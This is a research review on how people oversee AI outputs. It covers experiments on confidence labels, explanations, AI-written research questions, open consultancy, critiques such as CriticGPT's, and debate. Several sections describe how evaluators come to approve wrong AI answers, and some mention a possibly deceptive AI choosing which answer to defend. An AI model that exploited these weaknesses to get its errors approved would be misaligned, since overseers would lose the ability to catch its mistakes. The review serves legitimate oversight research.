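| 66% | 0.89 | 53% → 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% → 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% → 78% |

People were about as accurate as the AI when the scores were useless. With nearly perfect scores, they were much more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, even when the AI was right only 55% of the time. Most of the benefit came at the top of the range of score quality. At 0.76, close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured in real language models, people did only two points better than with useless scores. Each group had just over 20 people, so that difference could be due to chance.

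Misleading scores can undo the benefit. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The AI labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. When the label fitted (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the label was the wrong way round, the advice raised accuracy by two points. People tended to accept wrong answers labelled high-confidence and reject right answers labelled low-confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same labels, so the puzzles may account for part of the difference. But the difference is large and suggests that people act on such labels without knowing whether they are reliable.

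Even a well-calibrated confidence score can be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that has well-calibrated confidence and is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers would mean discarding more than half of the correct ones. The paper also cites a method by Farquhar and co-authors that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The method's average area under the curve was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

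Scores of that quality can help an organisation decide which outputs to check first, but seeing "95%" next to a wrong answer gives an evaluator another reason to approve it.

### Why explanations often raise acceptance

Most experiments have found that people given explanations simply follow the AI more, even though an explanation seems more helpful than a score because it gives them something to examine. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these findings. One meta-analysis found that AI help improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement. In another study, explanations with no useful content still raised trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors found that people who could see how a model had reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice its large mistakes.

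Mishra and colleagues think this happens because most explanations describe how the system reached its answer but add no evidence about the case. A loan officer who reads "refused because of low income and short employment" learns which facts the model used, but not whether this applicant would repay. The explanation may still make the decision seem sensible to the officer.

Explanations that contradict themselves are an exception. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* identifies explanations, sources and inconsistencies as among the features that shape people's reliance on AI answers. In research that Mishra and colleagues cite, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. This fits the earlier account of self-contradiction as a warning sign, but developers can't count on it because training tends to remove such contradictions.

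### Advice whose parts agree

Mishra and colleagues tested another kind of transparency, showing people the separate judgments behind the AI's verdict. In their experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria decided whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each car once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. Half of each group also got written explanations.

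The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the AI was right, but participants followed it anyway.

| | Overall verdict only | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agreed: followed wrong advice | 62.5% | 75.0% |
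| Partial verdicts disagreed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts disagreed: followed wrong advice | 53.8% | 53.3% |

When people could see that the two partial verdicts agreed, they accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their behavior. Nobody had told them what a disagreement meant, and they got no feedback that could have taught them.

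Two answers from the same model may share the same mistakes, and then their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The same applies when an evaluator asks a second copy of a model to confirm the first copy's answer. By comparison, if two independent experts are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are right 90% of the time when they agree.

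The written explanations also raised acceptance. People with explanations followed more of the right advice than people without them (74.6% against 69.9%) and about the same share of the wrong advice (62% against 60%). But a direct test found no evidence that explanations affected right and wrong advice differently. Accuracy was 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% for those who also saw the partial verdicts and explanations, still below the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI.

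So partial verdicts can raise accuracy and still be bad for oversight. Suppose an overseer reviews 400 outputs, 300 of them right, and all 400 come with partial verdicts that agree. At the rates in the table, showing the verdicts would prevent about 28 wrongful rejections and add about 12 false approvals. If a false approval is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the overseer would do better without the partial verdicts. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing them only when they disagree, provided that disagreement turns out to predict errors in the system being reviewed.

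### Questions, steps and deliberate absurdity

Designers can also keep the evidence the same and change how the AI presents it. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) wrote advice in eight rhetorical forms for 98 people judging whether 40 claims were true. Participants gave a first verdict and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. Overall, their accuracy rose from 56% to 72%.

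Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points when the advice gave a step-by-step explanation. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the explanation was that the wall had to withstand only swords and spears, so it did not need the strength of concrete, and that its builders used stone and packed earth. Stating the key fact directly also produced a clear gain.

Socratic questions produced no reliable gain, and people took 18 seconds longer per claim with them than with direct statements. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, people were asked how Nike and ASICS were connected. That question helps only someone who already knows that Knight co-founded Nike. The questions that worked well in Danry and colleagues' experiment contained the same information as the explanations. Turning advice into a question therefore seems to help only if the reader still gets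 the evidence or can easily find it.

One form mixed true facts with absurd claims, such as noble gases keeping up their high-class stature, to make readers suspicious. Accuracy rose by 18 points, perhaps because the text still included the useful fact. Confidence rose under all eight forms, including those that did not improve accuracy. The form people liked best, which surrounded the key point with related facts, did not significantly improve accuracy.

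These comparisons are only a rough guide. Each form had five claims of its own, so a form could have done well because its claims were easier to settle. The researchers also wrote the advice by hand from evidence they knew to be correct, whereas a language model can produce an equally orderly chain of steps for a false conclusion.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposes that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because people weigh the effort of using them against the expected benefit. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, people just accept the AI's answer. Five studies with 731 people tested this idea by having a simulated AI help participants find the exit of a maze. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was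 to use and how much money was at stake. The last study estimated the value of different explanations with a method that measures how much people value avoiding mental effort.

An explanation can make the solution to a maze much easier to check than to find. Someone who is told only "exit C" has to search the maze to verify it, but someone who sees the route drawn in can follow the line and notice if it crosses a wall. Similarly, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but if the AI proposes 89 and 97, a person can check the answer with a single multiplication.

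Under the earlier rule for worthwhile checks, an overseer can be right to skip a five-minute check. If an explanation cuts the time to 30 seconds, the same check may become worthwhile, even though the overseer is no more conscientious.

This account also fits the other experiments. The full explanations in de Jong and colleagues' network task gave people a quick way to check a route. The car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment could read the AI's explanation for rating a price as fair, but they could not easily test whether it was. Hedges helped people with medical questions when a search could settle the answer. Someone designing an approval screen can usefully test an explanation by measuring how long readers need to catch a wrong answer with it, and users' ratings of its clarity are a poor substitute.

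An easy check of an explanation verifies only what the explanation shows. For example, a route drawn through a maze proves that the exit can be reached, but not that the route is the shortest.

Machine-checked proof is the extreme case of making an AI's output easy to check. The AI writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The overseer doesn't have to follow the argument, so it no longer matters how persuasive it sounds. The overseer still has to confirm that the proof relies on no unwanted assumptions and that the formal statement matches what they wanted to know. Suppose someone asks for proof that a sorting program works and receives a valid proof that its output is always in order. A program that deletes every item and returns an empty list would also meet that requirement, so the overseer has to notice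 that the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

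## Guided research and confirmation bias in an oversight experiment

Someone judging an AI's legal argument or surgical recommendation usually knows less than the AI and has a search engine and limited time to check it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people in this position judge better when they get a list of questions to research. No other experiment comes as close to testing structured prompts on people who oversee a more knowledgeable model. The list did not help, and people with and without it became more confident in the model's wrong answers after trying to check them.

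### Letting the AI choose its answer

Researchers often compare a new oversight method with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and a person judges it. The experimenters usually assign the AI its answer and make it wrong half of the time. A judge who always agrees is right only half of the time, so a method can easily beat consultancy and still be less accurate than trusting the AI's own answer. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the AI. This baseline is harder to beat when the AI is accurate, and it is closer to ordinary approval work, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as a form of consultancy.

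Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) introduced the idea with an extra step, in which developers train the AI to make its chosen answer as convincing as possible. Roger argues that if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, even a deceptive AI will do best by choosing the true one. One commenter objected that a non-expert might find a proof that √3 is rational as convincing as a proof that it is irrational. Recchia and colleagues used a version without this training, as did Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The people in Recchia's experiments therefore faced a less persuasive AI than Roger had in mind.

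### An earlier success and a simpler explanation

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, reported that people could oversee an unreliable model just by talking to it. They used a design called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then work with the model, without expert help, and the researchers compare the results with answers known to be right.

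Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories that take at least 15 minutes to read. They had five minutes for each story. They could question the model however they liked, and they saw the right answer after each question.

| | People alone | Model alone, asked directly | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
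|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had removed a fifth participant from each group for doing better alone than the model, because the design requires people who know less than the model. They warn that participants sometimes accepted false claims with high confidence. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and people went from slightly underconfident to about five points overconfident. When the four people's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, their joint answer was wrong on 19% of those questions in MMLU and 12% in QuALITY.

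Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

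The length of the conversations is weak evidence for this, because people probably talk longer about hard questions. But the published scores fit the explanation well. Each question had four options, so a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If this person instead copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score rises to about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved with the model. The participants could therefore have made the whole gain without evaluating any of the model's arguments.

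Overseers who answer the familiar questions themselves and defer to the model on the others can catch its errors only while they have knowledge that the model lacks.

The reanalysis does not explain away the QuALITY result, where conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Participants in that task described asking the model for a quotation and then looking it up in the story. This gave them an easy way to check the model's answers, which people answering exam questions on an unfamiliar subject did not have.

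### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes a preliminary experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again, without using the internet. The researchers had selected the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each possible answer, a way of making people consider the opposite.

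| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the discussion | 55% |
| People after the discussion, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the discussion, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

People who had only the discussion did significantly worse than the model alone. People who had also read both arguments did not do significantly worse than the model, but they were not significantly more accurate than the other participants either. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong. This is the paper's most encouraging result for people who favour disconfirming prompts, though it comes from an exploratory analysis.

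Reading both arguments did not improve calibration. The group that read them had worse Brier scores, probably because, as in Cau and Spano's study, people who trusted the model more firmly scored better on the three in four questions that it got right.

Across both groups, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases in which the model was right. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.6, so participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. However, in 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses, worked out the answer from information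 in those responses, or did both. They would have fewer such chances to correct a model that made the same mistake consistently.

### Twenty minutes of research

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed participants with more time and access to outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well on a short version of the task, and paid them $17.50 per question. Over several weeks, each person worked through 48 two-choice questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Experts checked the answer key, and the researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find them by pasting the text into a search engine.

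For each question, participants followed the same steps:

1. They read the question and stated the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4 (the version from June 2023) with its reasoning, and stated the probabilities again. The instructions described the model as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.
3. They searched the internet for about 20 minutes, without using any generative AI, and stated the probabilities a final time.

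Half of the participants also received six research questions in the second step. GPT-4 had written these after reading its own answer, with instructions to help the reader check whether the answer was right, and had labelled each one high, medium or low priority. For example, one problem asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The high-priority questions asked for the exact meaning of each word, and a low-priority one asked about idioms.

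| Share of questions answered correctly | With research questions | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The research questions made no significant difference overall. The averages and their spread rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point on this set of questions. Neither group beat the 75% that people would have scored by agreeing with the model every time.

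Individual scores also suggest a lot of deference, since people who simply follow the same model will all get nearly the same score. The standard deviation was six percentage points in the guided group and four in the other. Another ten people did the same research without any AI help and also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points.

The guided group did worse only in the first wave. Before the second wave, the researchers rewrote the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, which may have encouraged better research in both groups. But the second wave was small, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests chance could explain the difference between the waves.

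The effect on confidence is more worrying for anyone who designs prompts. When the model was right, the guided group moved towards its answer less than the other group did, a difference about large enough to turn 80% confidence into 76%. When the model was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by the same amount. If the effect is real, the research questions made people doubt right answers more but not wrong ones, which is the opposite of what good calibration requires. This analysis was exploratory (p = 0.028), so it needs repeating. A planned analysis also found that confidence in the correct answer rose less with guidance (p = 0.010), but it treated everyone within a group as improving by the same amount, which probably overstates its certainty. A simple comparison of each person's improvement gave p = 0.09.

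### When finding nothing counts as support

Participants became more confident in the model's answer when they read it, and on average their confidence rose further after 20 minutes of trying to verify it. This happened even when the answer was wrong, and the second wave's bonus did not prevent it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But someone who weighs evidence correctly should on average become less sure of a false answer after researching it, because evidence favours the truth more often than not.

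The participants' explanations show how their confidence grew. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as support for the AI's answer. One followed all the research questions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right. This participant felt able to give the wrong answer a probability of 100%. Another, working on a question about hearsay (evidence of something said outside court), found several exceptions that seemed to allow it and no reason to choose the other option, so they kept the AI's answer. A third could not understand the legal sources and leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

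The third participant's reasoning justifies about 75% confidence, the model's actual accuracy, but it doesn't justify a rise in confidence after a search that found nothing. The first participant's reasoning could justify a small rise. By the formula for a check that finds no error, an evaluator who is 75% sure of an answer should become 79% sure after finding nothing in a search that would expose one error in five. Near certainty would require a search that almost never misses an error, and 20 minutes of reading about an unfamiliar branch of law is far less reliable than that.

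A wrong answer can also contain many true statements. In the Lojban example, four of the six research questions were about whether particular claims in the model's argument were correct. If an argument is wrong because it leaves out a rule, a person who checks its individual claims will confirm them. One participant described using this method, researching each suggested question to see whether the results matched the AI's answer, which they did.

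Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. The participants' accounts fit that explanation, but people could also have become surer of wrong answers by misreading difficult sources, whatever they believed beforehand. Experimenters could test between these explanations by showing some participants an argument for the opposite answer. If those participants found support for that answer in the same sources, the answer they saw first must have shaped how they searched or read.

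### How much the null result shows

Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong and judged whether each question was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They approved only 39% of the questions, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The approval rate ranged from 22% for Lojban to 56% for surgery. Each problem had at least one useful question among its six, but four problems had only one. A participant with time to pursue two questions could easily have spent all 20 minutes on useless ones.

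The weak questions are unsurprising, since the model that wrote them had also made the mistake. If GPT-4 had no information about a legal exception, it was unlikely to suggest looking for it. A stronger model might write better research questions about GPT-4's answers, but it would have the same problem when writing questions about its own mistaken answers.

Most participants were also laypeople in these subjects. Of all 116, including the ten without AI help, 16 said they had experience in medicine and ten in law. A surgeon could probably have made better use of the same six questions, as the theory of metacognitive conflict predicts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about clinicians checking notes or programmers reviewing code in a language they use every day.

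Recchia and colleagues limit the result to the simple methods they tested. They did not test multi-turn debate, for instance, and all their questions had just two answers. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence against the popular idea that telling conscientious people what to look up will make them good judges of answers they don't understand. These participants had money, time and a search engine, which is more than many raters have.

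### Whether any method has beaten open consultancy

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model, and more recent studies do not seem to provide one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% while consultancy did not help, but they assigned the consultant's answer, whereas in open consultancy the AI chooses it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used an AI as the judge. Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose its answer but also used AI judges, and having a second AI argue against that choice gave no consistent gain in overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the choice was wrong and lowered it when the choice was right.

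Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also assigned the consultant's side, but their detailed results allow an estimate of how open consultancy would have done. They had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Within the consultancy sessions, people gave the right final answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the AI chose its own side and was right in a share p of cases, then:

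expected accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

This reaches 70% when p is about 0.70. If people reacted to an answer the AI chose as they did to one it was assigned, an AI that was right more often than that about these claims would have given them better results in open consultancy than they got from debate. Debate might still be the better safeguard, because people in open consultancy would be as likely as before to accept the AI's wrong answers. But by this estimate, debate's ten-point lead over ordinary consultancy can disappear when the AI picks the answer it believes.

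### A better test of a disconfirming prompt

Some of GPT-4's research questions were prompts to look for something the model might have missed, and others were prompts to confirm what it had already written. A disconfirming prompt would direct the whole search towards the rival answer: "Suppose B is right. Which rule or fact would make it right? Look for that first." Nobody has tested this kind of prompt in Recchia and colleagues' setting. A good experiment would randomly assign people to at least five groups.

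| What participants get before they do their research | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer | The open consultancy baseline |
| The AI's answer and a neutral task of equal length, such as restating its argument | Measures the effect of pausing |
| The AI's answer and a disconfirming prompt written by the AI | Tests a method that could work without experts |
| The AI's answer and a disconfirming prompt written by an expert | Shows whether a failure comes from the idea or from poorly written prompts |
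| No answer until the research is finished | Shows whether seeing the answer first distorts the search |

The ten people in the last group who worked without AI were too few to support firm conclusions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answer, but another two scored 50% and 58%. If people who research independently are right 73% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will disagree with 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. An organisation could send those disagreements to an expert. People who read the model's answer first may lose that independence, which would remove most of the value of their second opinion.

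The main measure should be false approvals, reported alongside the share of right answers that people approve. Recchia and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an increase of four correct answers out of 48. Only 12 of the model's answers were wrong, so a prompt that only exposed errors would have had to help people catch four more of them to reach that target. Recruiting more people would be a better way to detect smaller effects than making errors unrealistically common.

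Experimenters should also keep the three probability ratings. A disconfirming prompt works if research lowers people's confidence in wrong answers without lowering it in right ones. One version could also ask people whose search finds nothing, "If the answer were wrong, how likely is it that this search would have shown it?" That question addresses the mistake these participants described most clearly and takes only a few seconds to answer.

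Recchia and colleagues also recommend testing whether extra time helps or harms people who start with the wrong belief. In their experiment, more time to research a wrong answer made people more confident in it. If an organisation responds to false approvals by giving reviewers more time, it could end up with the same errors and more confident reviewers, unless they use that time for a search that could prove the answer wrong.

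## Evidence, critiques and debate as help for human raters

The freelancers whom Recchia and colleagues hired searched for 20 minutes per question, but many did not know what evidence against the answer would look like. An AI assistant could show them by quoting a source that contradicts a sentence, describing a bug in a program or arguing for the rival answer. Each of these gives a rater a reason to doubt a specific output, which a pause or a general warning cannot do. But if the assistant only tells the rater what to conclude, the rater has a second AI output to judge and no better way of judging it.

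### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined both kinds of help using a task that raters do in practice. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

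The AI in the experiment was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, for example, it might quote one page on adults' daily requirement (40 mg) and another on the amount in strawberries (58.8 mg per 100 grams).

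The AI's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences. Online participants working without the AI were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

Although the AI was more accurate overall, the human raters were still useful where it was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the same verdict. For 280 sentences, this share was 62% or lower. The human raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of them, and the AI was right on 60.5%. When the researchers used the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

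They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. The method also works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was here.

For oversight, the bigger limitation is that no person reviews the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 236 verdicts wrong, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences that no human rater reviewed. Even if the raters had correctly judged all 280 sentences the AI was uncertain about, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

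### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. One group worked without the AI, and nine others saw different parts of its work, with about 72 people in each group. The table covers individual ratings of the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy | d′ |
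|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. The d′ values are also estimates, calculated by counting agreement with the AI's verdict as approval of it, whether or not the rater saw it.

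Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but made people far more likely to share its mistakes. The quotations made people better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, as measured by d′, while the reasoning and verdicts mostly made them more willing to agree with the AI.

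The harm from reasoning and verdicts is well supported (p < 0.001), but the benefit of quotations is less certain. Of the nine forms of help, only quotations significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine could be due to chance. Raters who saw only quotations also did not do significantly better than raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts together.

Still, quotations could plausibly be safer because, as Jain and colleagues suggest, the AI may find useful evidence even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotation about vitamin C has to compare the numbers, and can reach a different conclusion from the AI's. The software guaranteed that each quotation appeared word for word on the web page, so raters did not have to worry about invented ones. This also fits the view that explanations are useful when they make an answer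 easier to check.

Search results without the selected quotations did not significantly change raters' accuracy, and raters who saw only these results took longest. The AI therefore helped by finding the few relevant lines in many pages.

The researchers had tried to prevent overreliance in other ways. They told people in the instructions to be critical of the AI, and warned them on screen that its evidence could be misleading and its verdicts wrong. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts overrelied on it anyway. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. This bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy with or without AI help, and people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still followed the AI when it was wrong.

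### Explanations for both sides

If one explanation persuades people too easily, a possible remedy is to also show them an explanation for the opposite verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied how 80 crowdworkers checked claims with a language model's explanations or with passages from a search engine. The crowdworkers relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong. According to Jain and colleagues, this study and an earlier one found that explanations for both sides reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

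Jain's team found something similar when one group saw two complete analyses of each sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters made no more mistakes than people without help when the AI's preferred verdict was wrong, but the analyses also didn't help them when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of people working alone.

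If readers can't tell which of two fluent explanations is better, they can end up trusting the true one less as well as the false one. The test was not a fair trial of debate in general, though. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, neither analysis replied to the other, and the text was twice as long as in any other group, so some raters may have ignored it.

### When raters get better

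Jain and colleagues tested the combined system by recruiting 264 people to rate the uncertain sentences with the help of quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Together with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, this brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had worked without help.

Some of those two points probably came from practice, because the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. A third round supports this explanation, since unaided people were then right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The combined system reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations.

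The fullest form of help made these practised raters less accurate. Those who saw the quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, about four percentage points lower than those without help (p = 0.004). This makes sense if the raters had improved while the AI had not changed, because better raters lose more accuracy when they defer to a system that is right on only 60.5% of the cases it passes on. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff and never tests it again could therefore make its experienced staff less accurate.

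### Critiques written by a model

A critique raises doubt more directly, because it names a fault in the output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), researchers at OpenAI asked people to list as many faults as they could find in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. Some people worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. One critique was that a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game.

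People had deliberately written some of the summaries to contain a flaw that was hard to detect. The person who wrote each one later judged which of the faults listed for it were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
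| Invalid faults listed per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critiques helped people find many more real faults. The share of listed faults that were valid hardly changed, but people listed more in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose by about 70%. More than half of the raters still missed the planted flaw when they had eight critiques to read.

The critiques also made people stricter. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in minor faults, such as leaving out the names of someone's children. Lower ratings for such faults may be fair, but they could also mean that a list of complaints makes any text look worse.

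Saunders and colleagues had first tried an experiment closer to an approval decision, in which people chose the better of two answers. The researchers compared these choices with the combined judgment of five unaided people. Human-written critiques made people significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The researchers then switched to counting faults, where effects were easier to measure. Their main result is therefore good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but much weaker evidence that critiques help people make better decisions.

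### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a stronger critic for computer programs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug. The contractors then rated critiques of those programs, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, with RLHF.

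Raters can test a useful critique themselves instead of taking it on trust. For example, CriticGPT reviewed a short program that was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "safedir". The program checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer who had missed this could confirm it in a minute by trying a folder called "safedir2".

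CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the group that rates ChatGPT's outputs, with a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and look things up. The researchers think the reviewers found fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know the software libraries involved.

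But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and could delete or change its comments, they wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They removed some of its mistakes but seldom added a problem it had missed.

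Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so the developers had to choose a balance. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would lead to the best ratings. Their main tests could not determine this, because every program in them had a known bug. The tests measured how often a critic finds faults in bad programs, without measuring how often it leads a reviewer to reject a good one.

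The researchers also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. This version wrote one critique instead of searching for the best of several. Most of the answers were not programs. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

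The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, which were probably worse than average, whereas the answers behind the 6% were not selected this way. Some reviewers may also have accepted a plausible but wrong critique. Even so, the result suggests that many "flawless" ratings are wrong, and that a critic can direct a second reviewer to some of them. In the remaining 76% of cases, the critique did not convince the reviewer that the answer had a serious problem.

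### Two experts before a judge

A rater who receives a critique still has to decide whether it is right. Debate adds an opponent that can answer the critique. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for different answers in front of a human judge, which gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

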